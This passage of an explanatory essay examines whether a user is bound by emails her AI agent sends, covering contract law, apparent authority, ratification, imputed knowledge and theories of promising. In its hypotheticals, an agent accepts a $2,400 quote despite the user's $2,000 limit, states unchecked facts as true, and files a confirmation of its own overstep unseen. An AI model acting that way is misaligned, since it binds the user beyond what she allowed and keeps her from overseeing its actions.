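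Pearce ruled against her and ordered the sale to go ahead. He asked whether the solicitor's name was there to authenticate the email, that is, to show that the solicitor stood behind its contents. He found that it was, because someone had deliberately set Outlook to add the footer, and the solicitor knew it would appear and had typed "Many thanks" just above it. An earlier English case, *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006), reached the opposite result for an email address that appeared only in the header. Leurer recounts that the judge considered the address incidental and not intended as a signature.

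New York's appeal courts have disagreed about whether a name that email software adds automatically counts as a signature. State law requires the parties or their lawyers to sign an agreement that settles a lawsuit. In *Forcelli v. Gelco* (2013), an insurer's claims adjuster sent an email confirming a $230,000 settlement over a car accident, signed "Thanks Brenda Greene". A week later a judge dismissed the claims against the people her company insured, who then denied that they had settled. The appeal court enforced the deal unanimously, according to the National Law Review's *Does My Email Communication Constitute Binding Agreement*. Pospis Law's *Claims Adjuster’s Email Sufficient to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2013) quotes the court's reasoning that Greene had "purposefully added her name", rather than having software add it to every message.

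Another branch of the same court abandoned that distinction eight years later in *Matter of Philadelphia Ins. Indem. Co. v Kendall* (Moulton, 2021), which concerned a driver's claim for insurance money after a collision. Her lawyer had emailed the insurer's lawyer, "Confirmed - we are settled for 400K." Neither lawyer knew that an arbitrator had awarded her $975,000 three days before. When her lawyer found out, he demanded the larger sum, and a lower court let her out of the settlement, partly because his name in the email might have been pre-filled.

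Moulton and three other judges unanimously reversed that decision. They held that a lawyer signs by sending the email from an account identified as his own, so it didn't matter whether he had retyped his name. They thought the older rule encouraged pointless arguments over who or what had typed the name. Moulton noted that New York's highest court had not decided whether emails can meet the signature rule for settlements.

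A person still has to send something to be held to a deal. In *Kataldo v. Atlantic Chevrolet Cadillac* (2018), the only email confirming a settlement came from the side that wanted to enforce it, and the court refused to hold the plaintiff to the settlement (New York Appellate Digest, 2018).

### When a program writes the whole message

In all these cases, a person decided to send that particular message. Achter chose the emoji, Rees's solicitor wrote out the terms, and Kendall's lawyer wrote "Confirmed". Software supplied at most the sender's name and contact details. But Nadia's agent chose every word of its email to the decorator and sent it without her seeing it.

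The decorator can argue that this makes no difference to him, because he would have received the same message either way. Pearce gave weight to the similar point that someone who receives an email footer cannot tell whether the sender typed the name or a program added it. He also accepted that a general decision to put a footer on all emails could be as good as a decision about one email. By analogy, Nadia made a general decision to let software answer her mail. If she could defeat the contract by proving that she never read the reply, the decorator would depend on logs and settings that only she could see.

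Nadia can argue that a signature requires somebody to intend to sign. New York's statute defines an electronic signature as something a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record", and Ottaviani (2013) points out in *Email Exchange Creates Binding Settlement Agreement Per UETA* that this wording is familiar from UETA. Moulton likewise wrote about a lawyer who presses "send" intending to pass on an offer or acceptance. A footer is not a close parallel, because Rees's solicitor knew exactly what Outlook would add, while Nadia knew only that her agent would write something. Barrington-Foote's point about stopping to think also supports her, because nobody stopped to think about the decorator's quote.

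In his opinion's only remark about AI, Moulton wrote that an email from a lawyer's account is presumed to be authentic, but that the lawyer may rebut this by showing that it was the product of a hacker or "of artificial intelligence". Nadia could quote that line, but Moulton was comparing such emails to forgeries. He probably meant a fake made by an outsider, not a reply from a program that the account's owner had set up to answer mail.

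For contracts that need a signature, Nadia's argument seems the better one unless her instructions were specific. If she tells her agent to accept £175,000 for a plot of land and put her name to the agreement, she intends to sign that agreement. If she tells it to "handle my inbox", it's hard to say she intends to sign anything in particular. The argument helps her little when a contract needs no signature, because the court then asks how a reasonable decorator would read the message and whether the message counts as hers.

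### Nadia's reply to the decorator

Suppose the decorator wrote the evening before, "I can paint your hall for $2,400 and start Monday." Whether the reply counts as Nadia's depends on the authority she gave her agent, but we assume for now that it does.

The decorator's message named the job, the price and the starting date. He and Nadia still had to settle the color and the number of coats, but customers and decorators often do that later. He had not withdrawn the quote by the next morning. The reply "Yes, $2,400 works, please start Monday" accepts what he proposed without adding or reserving anything. Unless a local consumer law requires more, Nadia probably has a contract with him.

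If the decorator had sent only an estimate of about $2,400, the agent's reply would be the first offer. He could accept it by writing "See you Monday", but Nadia could withdraw it until he did.

Suppose the messages accepting the job don't include a price. The decorator writes, "I could do your hall on Monday," and the agent answers, "Yes, please start Monday." If he quoted $2,400 earlier in the thread, a court can read the messages together. If nobody mentioned a price, a court might decide that they had agreed on a reasonable one, or that they had not finished negotiating. Once he has painted the hall at Nadia's request, she will almost certainly owe him a reasonable amount. If she cancels on Sunday, she has a fair argument that they never had a contract. Barrington-Foote noted that the essential terms vary with the deal. In the flax case, they included the delivery date.

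Suppose instead that the agent had written, "Thanks, $2,400 sounds fair. Let me check and get back to you." The agent has approved the price but not accepted the offer, so there is no contract. The decorator can wait, withdraw his quote or book another customer for Monday. If the agent had added "See you Monday!", the decorator would have some reason to think the checking was a formality.

Finally, suppose the decorator has turned away another customer to keep Monday free. If he and Nadia already have a contract, this affects how much he loses if she cancels. If they don't, turning the customer away doesn't create one, and when and why he did so matters. If he did so before Nadia's agent had answered, or after it wrote "Let me check", he took the risk himself.

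The decorator has a better claim if he refused the other job because of a clear "Yes, please start Monday" that fell short of a contract only because nobody had agreed on a price. US courts can then apply promissory estoppel, which lets them enforce a promise, as far as justice requires, if the person who made it should have expected the other party to rely on it and the other party did. A court might award the decorator what he lost by refusing the other job, rather than his full profit on Nadia's hall. English courts generally do not let someone sue on promissory estoppel alone. German law can compensate a person whose negotiating partner carelessly led them to expect a contract.

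A judge can sympathize with a party who relied on an agreement without deciding the case on that basis. Judge Pearce found it unattractive that Rees had tried to back out after the tribunal canceled its hearing, but he still treated the signature as a question of principle.

### Statements that are not promises

An AI agent can also cause trouble with a reply that promises nothing. Suppose the decorator asks, before quoting a price, whether anyone has stripped the old wallpaper. The agent finds an email in which Nadia said she planned to do it and answers, "Yes, the walls are bare plaster." He quotes $2,400 on that basis, the agent accepts, and on Monday he finds three layers of wallpaper.

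Nadia never promised to strip the walls, but the decorator based his price on the message. Misrepresentation is the legal term for a false statement of fact that leads someone into a contract. If the statement counts as Nadia's, the decorator can probably cancel the contract, in many places even if the mistake was honest. In practice, he would more likely ask for a higher price.

Compensation is harder to get. He would usually have to show that Nadia was dishonest or careless, and courts are more willing to impose a duty of care on a business that gives its customers information. A Canadian tribunal, for example, ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares. If Nadia was careless, it was in letting software answer questions about her house when it had no way to check the answers.

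The wording of a reply can decide whether it is a statement or a promise. "Nadia will let you in at nine" sounds like a commitment, while "Nadia is usually home on Mondays" describes her habits. A decorator who gets the first message, drives an hour and finds the door locked will think Nadia broke a promise.

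## What if the agent agrees to something the user never authorised?

Suppose that a week before the decorator wrote, Nadia had added a rule to her agent's settings: "Don't agree to pay anyone more than $2,000 without asking me." The agent accepted his $2,400 quote anyway. The decorator doesn't know about the rule. He made a clear offer and received a clear yes, so he has a contract with Nadia if the agent's yes counts as hers.

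The agent had no actual authority to send that message. But if only actual authority counted, customers could get out of any deal by producing an instruction that the other side never saw. Agency law prevents this with the doctrine of apparent authority, but lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine works when the go-between is a program.

### A reasonable belief, traceable to the principal

US courts often take the rule on apparent authority from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). It summarises case law, and judges follow it because they find it persuasive, although no legislature enacted it. Section 2.03 defines apparent authority as the power of "an agent or other actor" to affect a principal's legal relations with a third party. The third party must reasonably believe that the actor has authority, and that belief must be "traceable to the principal's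 manifestations". A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys meaning to others, such as giving someone a job title.

In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the scholar who was in charge of drafting the Restatement, discusses two cases that show the doctrine's reach and limits. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a record company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that compared live voices with recordings. The company had privately told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. He instead promised unconditional fees, which were standard in the music business. The company had to honor them because the singers had no reason to suspect a restriction that was unheard of in their trade.

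In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), Albert Arillotta arranged by email to buy old railcars for scrap, took them away, and paid with a check for $115,757.36 that bounced. His email address ended in recoveryexpress.com, so the seller sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address but did not employ him. The judge dismissed the claim because an address shows that its holder has some connection with a company, but not what he may buy for it. If an address were enough, a night watchman who had one could sign the same contracts as the president.

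Nadia's secret $2,000 limit therefore won't protect her if something she did led the decorator to believe the software had authority to agree. But he can't rely only on the software's statements. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

The decorator may still be able to rely on estoppel, under section 2.05 of the Restatement. Even if Nadia never indicated that her agent had authority, she may be liable if she carelessly caused the decorator to believe that the deal was hers and he justifiably changed his position because of that belief, for instance by turning away another customer. Just writing "Monday, hall" in his diary would not count as a change of position.

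### Can a program be an "other actor"?

The words "or other actor" extend apparent authority to people who are not agents, such as a recently dismissed employee who still visits the usual suppliers. Read literally, the words could cover software too, but the rest of the Restatement makes that reading harder. Under section 1.01, an agent must consent to the job, and under section 3.05, any "person" may ordinarily act for another.

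The Restatement's comments treat a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. DeMott compares it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same position as someone whose fax machine malfunctioned. DeMott contrasts the user with an employer, who may not have to pay when an employee goes off on a "frolic" and injures somebody. The user cannot make that argument about her software. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, similarly calls the statutory label "electronic agent" oxymoronic because agents in that field of law are people.

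Courts have disagreed about what the user of a faulty device owes. In the English case *Henkel v Pape* (1870), a telegraph clerk turned an order for three rifles into an order for "the" rifles, and the seller shipped fifty. The buyer had to pay for only three. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a telegraph company dropped the word "ten" from a seller's price of "two ten". Maine's highest court reasoned that the seller had to honor the lower price because the seller had chosen to use the telegraph. In both cases, though, the telegraph garbled what a person had decided to say. Nadia had decided nothing about the decorator, and her agent's message arrived as the agent wrote it.

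### DeMott and Mik

DeMott returned to the subject in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Mik (2026) reviews the article, mostly with approval, in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. DeMott still holds that an AI agent is a tool "created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the legal agent of neither. Agency is a relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty and can be made to pay for losses, and software can neither owe loyalty nor be made to pay.

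But DeMott thinks parts of agency law could still apply. Apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone holds out a "non-person tool" in dealings with others. The decorator can't see what Nadia told her software or whether it was working properly. If he reasonably relied on how she presented it, she shouldn't be able to defeat his claim by pointing to her settings.

Mik makes two objections to applying the doctrine of apparent authority here. First, it may be redundant, because if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway. Second, a counterpart can't believe in an agent's authority without noticing that there is an agent, and Mik doubts that a customer who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's site thinks of the bot and the company as two entities. The doctrine would be even harder to apply if the software worked invisibly, or if two AI agents dealt with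 each other.

The objection about the unseen agent is serious for messages from Nadia's mailbox. The redundancy objection is weaker than it looks, because calling something a tool doesn't settle what its user agreed to. If a builder sends a quote with a wrong total from his calculator, he must usually stand by it because he sent it, not because he owns the calculator. Nadia didn't send anything herself, so a court that called her agent a tool would still have to explain why the tool's choice of words counts as hers, and when a counterpart should have realized something had gone wrong.

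DeMott's approach has a difficulty too. Suppose the agent writes, "I can approve quotes up to $5,000 for Nadia." If the agent is her tool, this is arguably her own statement, and the decorator can trace his belief to it. If the agent is a separate actor, the statement is only an agent's claim about its own powers, which isn't enough. A court that used both ideas would have to decide which one applies to that sentence.

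### Should agency law expand?

Some scholars would treat the software more like a human assistant. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argued that courts could regard a program as its operator's legal agent without first making it a legal person. The operator would then be bound by what the program agreed to within its actual or apparent authority, but could escape a deal outside both. *The Phantom Agent* similarly describes AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable people.

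Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a principal who tells an assistant to send a document overnight for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The post office charges $75 and UPS charges $95. An assistant who picks UPS because the mail has been unreliable is probably still within the authority given, since the instruction left some room for judgment. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50. AI agents also receive incomplete instructions, but they have no money of their own to cover an overspend.

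The counterpart also loses a protection when the agent is software. A human who claims to act for somebody else implicitly guarantees that they have the authority to do so, which lawyers call an implied warranty of authority. If the claim is false and the principal escapes the contract, the counterpart can sue the go-between instead. If Nadia's human assistant had wrongly accepted the $2,400 quote and Nadia owed nothing, the decorator could have sought his losses from the assistant. He can't sue software, so he has to recover his losses from Nadia, or perhaps from the company that built the agent, or bear them himself. Anyone who argues that users should be released from unauthorized deals because AI agents resemble human ones has to address this difference.

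Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, now argue against applying agency law directly to software. They use it to identify harms to avoid and look to engineering for remedies, such as limits built into the interfaces through which programs place orders. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also uses agency law to analyze the risks, along with the economics of delegation. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks the tools to address developers, who keep influencing an agent's actions while it supposedly works for the user. If the developer's design made Nadia's agent ignore her limit, a rule about principals and agents would do little to address the developer's role.

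### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit canceled the March order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the three judges that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. The ruling seems at first to support the view that an AI agent's acts are its user's.

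The agent is part of Perplexity's Comet browser, which runs on the user's machine. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon argued that these instructions meant Perplexity itself was visiting the site. Perplexity answered that the agent was software with no intent apart from the user's, and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

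Smith began with the wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. It punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read that word to mean a person. The agent was a tool under that statute, however advanced it was. The judges also relied on the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and they worried that Amazon's interpretation might expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

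Quoting the passage about tools and users wouldn't help the decorator much. The judges were interpreting a statute about entering computers, which is different from agreeing to a contract, and they wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The case also didn't involve a user who complained that the agent had gone beyond her instructions.

The ruling also leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, as Smith noted. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that contract and tort claims remain open, and that the judges were only assessing, early in the lawsuit, how likely Amazon was to win. If the facts were different, for example if an agent reached Amazon directly from its developer's servers, the developer might count as the one gaining access. In September the Ninth Circuit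 refused Amazon's request to reconsider the August ruling, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for the idea that whoever deploys an AI system must keep its promises. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the airline's chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after traveling if he applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. He applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims made after travel. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

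The tribunal rejected that argument and treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. It found the airline liable for negligent, or careless, misrepresentation, but did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract or had apparent authority to change the fare rules. Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages.

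That ground might help the decorator over the agent's false answer about the walls, but it doesn't help him enforce a yes. The decision does suggest that Nadia would fail if she argued that her agent was a separate being responsible for its own emails. Mik also finds indirect support in the decision. The tribunal treated the website as part of the airline rather than as its agent, so it had no reason to consider apparent authority.

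### A message from Nadia's own mailbox

The decorator's case depends heavily on how the agent presented itself. Suppose first that it wrote from Nadia's usual address and signed with her name, and the decorator assumed she had typed the message. He had no belief about anyone's authority to act for her, because he did not know anyone else was involved.

The Restatement has a rule for the opposite situation, in which the counterpart sees the agent but doesn't know about the principal. Under section 2.06(2), the hidden principal can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than the counterpart would reasonably have expected if he had known about the principal. Here the counterpart knows about Nadia but not about the software. It would be odd if her secret limit protected her more because she also kept the software secret.

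Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 2011, after a woman's partner used her eBay account to auction restaurant equipment. The court applied the rules on authority by analogy, even though bidders saw only her account and had not noticed a second person. It held that she owed the winning bidder nothing, because she had not known what her partner was doing and failing to keep her login details safe was not enough to commit her. Nadia is in a weaker position, because she deliberately gave her agent access to her mailbox so that it could send messages in her name.

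*CSX* wouldn't help Nadia either. Arillotta had a company email address, but he wrote as himself, and the seller had to guess his role. Nadia's decorator had no such doubt, because people can obviously agree to have their own halls painted. Whether a court calls the software a tool, adapts the rules on authority or relies on estoppel, Nadia would probably be liable to the decorator over the $2,400 deal despite her limit. Under estoppel, he would have to show that he had changed his plans, and he might recover only what he lost by doing so.

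### An agent with its own name and address

If the reply had instead come from a separate address, signed "Iris, Nadia's AI assistant", the decorator would have seen two actors. Mik's objection about the unseen agent would no longer apply, and apparent authority would fit much better. He would have to show what Nadia did to make him trust Iris.

If she had written, "Iris will settle the price with you," he would have a strong case, and her $2,000 limit would be no better a defence than Edison's private instructions about fees. He would also have a good case if Iris had agreed to two earlier jobs at similar prices and Nadia had paid for both. Riedl and Desai list the signs that lead people to trust a human agent, such as a title, a business card or a purchase order with the agent's name on it, and point out that the principal is responsible for managing them.

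If Nadia had done none of this, and he had only Iris's own signature to go on, he would lose under the usual rules of agency, because an agent can't establish its authority just by claiming it. If the software is treated as her tool, he may win, because what Iris wrote was in effect what Nadia wrote. The tool view seems fairer to him, since she could have made the software ask her first and he couldn't. But it exposes her to claims from strangers she never presented Iris to.

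He might point out that Iris must have had permission to reach Nadia's calendar and payment card. That proves little. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the technical protocols that connect agents to other systems can establish that an agent had permission to use a resource, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

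What counts as a reasonable belief is also less settled than in *Kidd*. The singers knew how their business normally paid performers, but a decorator has no comparable custom to rely on when judging what an AI assistant may spend. If he had read that agents such as Meta's ask their users before making a purchase, he might take a yes from Iris as a sign that Nadia had approved it. But that belief would come from Meta, and section 2.03 requires it to be traceable to something Nadia herself said or did. At most, she could be said to have chosen a product with that reputation.

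### An agent with known limits

If the decorator knew that Iris wasn't authorised to agree to more than $2,000, he can't reasonably have believed that it could accept $2,400. The tool view leads to the same result, because a reasonable person who knew about the limit would not read the message as Nadia's consent. Users therefore have a reason to tell the other party about such limits in advance.

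General awareness that AI makes mistakes probably doesn't defeat his claim, or no one could safely rely on an AI agent's acceptance of an ordinary price. A strange deal or negotiation could defeat it. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts a social media post about a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British business's chatbot to invent a discount and raise it to 80%. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business canceled, refunding the deposit. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally have to honor what their chatbots promise, but accepts that this customer's conduct made the case easier for the business. A decorator who coaxed Iris from $2,000 to $2,400 by repeating that Nadia "wouldn't mind" would have a similar problem.

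A user may also change an agent's limits after the counterpart has come to rely on the agent. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as the counterpart can reasonably believe that nothing has changed. If Nadia let Iris agree to $3,000 jobs all spring and lowered the limit in June, she should tell the decorator as well as Iris.

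### Accepting the deal afterwards

Nadia may lose a good defense by what she does after she finds out about the deal. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", with the result that the act counts as if an agent had done it with actual authority. She can affirm the deal openly, by writing "See you Monday", or through conduct that a reasonable person would take as consent.

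Silence can count as consent when speaking up would be natural and easy, though it usually doesn't. If Nadia reads the agent's reply at noon on Friday, knows that the decorator plans to start on Monday and says nothing while he buys the paint, a court could well find that she ratified the deal. She hasn't ratified it if she writes to him within the hour to say that the agent sent the message without her approval.

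Keeping a benefit can also count as ratification if she had a real choice. If she sees the painter start work and lets him finish, she can hardly object to the bill. If she was away and comes home to a painted hall, she can't return the paint, so living with it is little evidence that she accepted the deal. He may still be able to claim a reasonable sum for the work, but that claim wouldn't depend on ratification.

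She also can't ratify only the parts she likes. She can't hold him to the Monday start and insist on paying $2,000. She can suggest those terms, but he may refuse.

Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts. A user who sees a $39 charge and assumes it was a single payment has not knowingly accepted a subscription that renews every month. But a court may hold users to a deal if they chose to go ahead without learning those facts, for instance by ignoring the service's welcome email.

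Ratification fits software awkwardly because the act must have been "done by another". The American Law Institute reports a case in which a company sent an unlawful text message advertisement and the plaintiff argued that five other businesses had ratified it. The Ninth Circuit held that a business can't ratify the act of someone who neither was its agent nor purported to be. Iris does purport to act for Nadia, but a message from Nadia's own mailbox purports to come from Nadia herself, and if Iris is merely a tool, there is no "other" who did the act.

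A court could avoid the problem by treating her later conduct as a new acceptance. The result would usually be the same, except for timing. Ratification takes effect from the date of the original act, while a new acceptance takes effect only from the day she gives it, and the decorator might have withdrawn his quote by then.

### Does the user know what the agent knows?

Suppose the decorator sends a confirmation on Friday, "Looking forward to Monday, $2,400 as agreed," and the agent reads it and files it without Nadia ever seeing it. If a human assistant had read it, Nadia would generally be treated as knowing what it said, because the message was relevant to the assistant's duties. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. The rule stops employers from protecting themselves by having staff read unwelcome messages for them.

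Under the same rule, an AI agent could in effect approve its own mistake. If it exceeded its limit, then read and filed the confirmation, Nadia would seem to have known and stayed silent. Courts generally don't let human agents ratify their own unauthorised acts, and they would have at least as much reason to stop an AI agent from doing so. Ratification should depend on when Nadia herself found out, or deliberately avoided finding out.

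DeMott uses the doctrine of imputed knowledge to warn against treating AI systems as legal agents too readily. According to Mik, DeMott accepts that the doctrine could "simplify litigation", since counterparts often struggle to prove what a principal knew. But it could mean that users are deemed to know everything their software has processed or inferred. Mik is more skeptical, because the doctrine was made for knowledge in human brains. A model's "knowledge" is spread across its numerical weights, where it is hard to extract, and people can argue endlessly about whether software knows anything.

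For a personal agent, a court can resolve much of the problem without deciding what software knows. If the decorator emailed on Thursday that his price didn't include removing wallpaper, the message reached Nadia's mailbox, and the court can ask whether he was entitled to expect her to read it. The log may show when the agent opened it. It would be much harder to justify holding her to a fact that no message contained, such as one about old plaster that the model could have worked out from its training data.

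## Does accepting an invitation on someone's behalf create an obligation?

The host invited Nadia to dinner on Saturday, and her agent replied, "Yes, I'd love to come." Accepting a friend's invitation almost never creates a contract, though an equally definite reply to an offer to paint a hall could. What Nadia owes the host is therefore mostly a moral matter, and it depends on why promises bind people, which philosophers still dispute.

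### Why courts leave dinners alone

English courts enforce an agreement only if the parties intended to create legal relations, that is, to be legally bound. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Balfour v. Balfour* (1919). An engineer employed by the government of Ceylon sailed back there in 1916, while his wife stayed in England on her doctor's advice. He promised her £30 a month until she rejoined him. The marriage later broke down and she sued for the money. The trial judge ruled for her, but all three appeal judges voted to reverse the decision.

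Lord Justice Atkin gave two ordinary examples of agreements that are not contracts: two people agree to take a walk together, or one offers hospitality and the other accepts. He reasoned that people who make such arrangements never mean to sue on them, and that if they could, the small courts "would have to be multiplied one hundredfold". His colleague Warrington thought the husband was still "bound in honour" to pay for as long as he could afford to.

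Courts judge this intention by the objective test, so it doesn't matter that Nadia had no intention about the dinner. A reasonable host who reads "I'd love to come" wouldn't think the reply could be enforced in court.

American law starts from the opposite rule. Section 21 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, does not require the parties to intend legal consequences, although a sign that they don't want any may prevent a contract. But Klass's *Intent to Contract* notes that intention can still matter in the United States for domestic and social arrangements. According to the Restatement's comments, a social plan is a contract only if the people making it show in some unusual way that they meant it as one. In an older American treatise, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Reference To Legal Relations*, an agreement to sell a horse may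 be a contract, but an agreement to dine at another's house is only a social engagement.

UETA doesn't change any of this, because its limit to business, commercial and governmental affairs leaves out a dinner among friends.

### When a social plan becomes enforceable

A social plan can become a contract once people agree to share costs or winnings. In the English case *Simpkins v Pays* (1955), a woman, her granddaughter and their lodger entered a newspaper competition together every week in the woman's name. When an entry won £750, the lodger sued for a third and got it, because the three had agreed to share any prize. In *Kalaivani Jaipal Kirishani v George Major*, the trial judge ordered a man to return £8,888 that his former partner had given him to invest, because they had clearly agreed that he would repay it.

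Suppose a friend of Nadia's writes, "I can get concert tickets for $90 each. Shall I buy you one? You can pay me back." If the agent answers "Yes please" and the friend buys the ticket, the friend has a reasonable claim to $90, provided the agent's yes counts as Nadia's. The same would be true of her share of a rented cabin. In both cases, her promise to turn up remains a social one.

The host's spending on food is different because nobody agreed that guests would pay for it. An American lawyer might try promissory estoppel, which can protect someone who relied on a promise. But according to a comment reproduced in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, courts consider whether the reliance was reasonable, definite and substantial, and how formal the promise was. A host who bought an extra portion of fish after a one-line message is unlikely to persuade a court.

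### Four accounts of why promises bind

An agreement to meet a friend at a pub may create a moral duty without a legal one, as E-Law Resources' *Intention to create legal relations* puts it. It hardly matters that the agent didn't write "I promise". The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses accepting an invitation as an example of an act that obliges people without any explicit agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008).

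On the convention view, promising is a human invention, and its rules determine what counts as a promise. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that a promise is "not intelligible naturally, nor antecedent to human conventions". On his account, people saw how useful it was to rely on each other's word and came to feel that breaking it was wrong. John Rawls compared promises to home runs, which nobody could hit without the rules of baseball. Under his rule, a person who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X unless an excuse applies. The promise must be voluntary and deliberate. He argued that someone who benefits from a fair practice of promising and then breaks its rules free-rides on everyone who keeps them.

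T. M. Scanlon objected that if Nadia fails to turn up, she wrongs the host, not the whole community of people who keep promises. Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, replies that a convention view can explain this too. Scanlon's own explanation, the best-known expectation view, starts from what the host has been led to believe. His Principle F applies when one person intentionally leads another to expect that she will do something, knows that the other wants to be sure of it, and aims to give that assurance, and both understand all this. She must then do it, unless the other releases her or she has some special justification.

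Principle F can apply even if the host has spent nothing. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (Pomona College, 2023) recounts Scanlon's example of a man who asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The man would have done nothing differently without the promise, but it still binds. Some other expectation theorists think that breaking a promise wrongs the other person only if they lose something by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Judith Jarvis Thomson as the main example.

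Joseph Raz and David Owens hold that people have the power to bind themselves by acts intended to do so. Philosophers call this a normative power because it changes what someone is obliged to do. Hume mocked the idea by comparing it to transubstantiation. Raz answers that people have the power because it is valuable to them, giving them more control over their lives and letting them cooperate. Owens adds that the person who receives a promise gains authority. If a friend promises someone a lift home, that person gains the right to require it, and often wants this right for its own sake. A host who receives Nadia's promise would gain some authority over how she spends her Saturday evening.

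Margaret Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment. It exists once each person has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know this. The commitment belongs to the two of them together and is more than a pair of matching private decisions.

### If Nadia told the agent to accept

Suppose Nadia had written, "Tell the host I'll come on Saturday." All four accounts would then imply that she should go. She chose to accept, she wanted the host to count on her, and the agent only carried the message.

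Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, call such a message a proxy speech act. A spokesperson who announces that a city council has approved a new bus station isn't approving the station herself, and may have voted against it. Green and Michel argue that suitably sophisticated machines could also speak as proxies, as long as they stay within the commitments of the person or body they speak for. They imagine a police robot that stops speeding drivers and decides whether to warn or fine them. If it warns a driver, the police department has given the warning.

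The accounts differ if Nadia changes her mind an hour later, before the host has bought or planned anything. Thomson requires a loss, which suggests that a quick cancellation wrongs nobody. For Scanlon and Owens, Nadia still needs the host's consent, even though hosts nearly always give it. She can ask for it by saying "Something has come up, would you mind if I didn't come?", but if she just says "I'm not coming", she is only announcing that she is about to break her promise.

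### If the agent had charge of her calendar

Now suppose Nadia had told the agent to manage her calendar and answer invitations as it saw fit. She knew it would accept some of them, but she had never heard of this dinner.

The convention view makes the outcome depend on current practice. Hosts have long treated a yes from someone's secretary as that person's yes, and may come to treat software the same way. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) proposes that law or convention can settle who answers for a machine's words by assigning those words to someone as proxy speech. Rawls requires a promise to be deliberate, which creates some difficulty because Nadia deliberated about the arrangement but not about the dinner. But his point about fairness counts against her. She benefits from prompt replies and from friends who keep places for her, so she can't fairly disown the replies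 that turn out inconvenient.

Whether Principle F applies to Nadia depends largely on how general an intention can be. She intended hosts to rely on the agent's answers, but she wasn't trying to assure this particular host of anything. Scanlon's defence of the principle suggests that she has little to complain about if it does apply. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that people can easily avoid the obligation by adding that they may change their minds. Nadia could have had the agent write, "Saturday looks free, but Nadia will confirm."

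Raz's account can allow for delegation, because Nadia set the agent up intending its replies to commit her. But he justifies the power to promise by the control it gives people over their lives, and delegating it gives Nadia more control only if the agent chooses roughly as she would. If it accepts dinner with a former business partner she has avoided for years, she loses control of that evening, and she could reasonably say she never meant to delegate that decision.

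Gilbert's account is the hardest to satisfy. A joint commitment requires both people to know that each is ready to commit, and Nadia doesn't know about the dinner. On a strict reading, she and the host are not committed to anything until she finds the entry in her calendar and lets it stand.

Promise Theory, a formal model of how independent agents cooperate, rules out delegated promises. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states its basic principle as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." Under that rule, Nadia's software could promise to put the dinner in her calendar and remind her of it, but not that she would go. The rule is an assumption of the model, so it doesn't show that a secretary who accepts an invitation for an employer misleads the host. It does separate what software can reliably deliver from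 what depends on Nadia.

### If she didn't know it could accept

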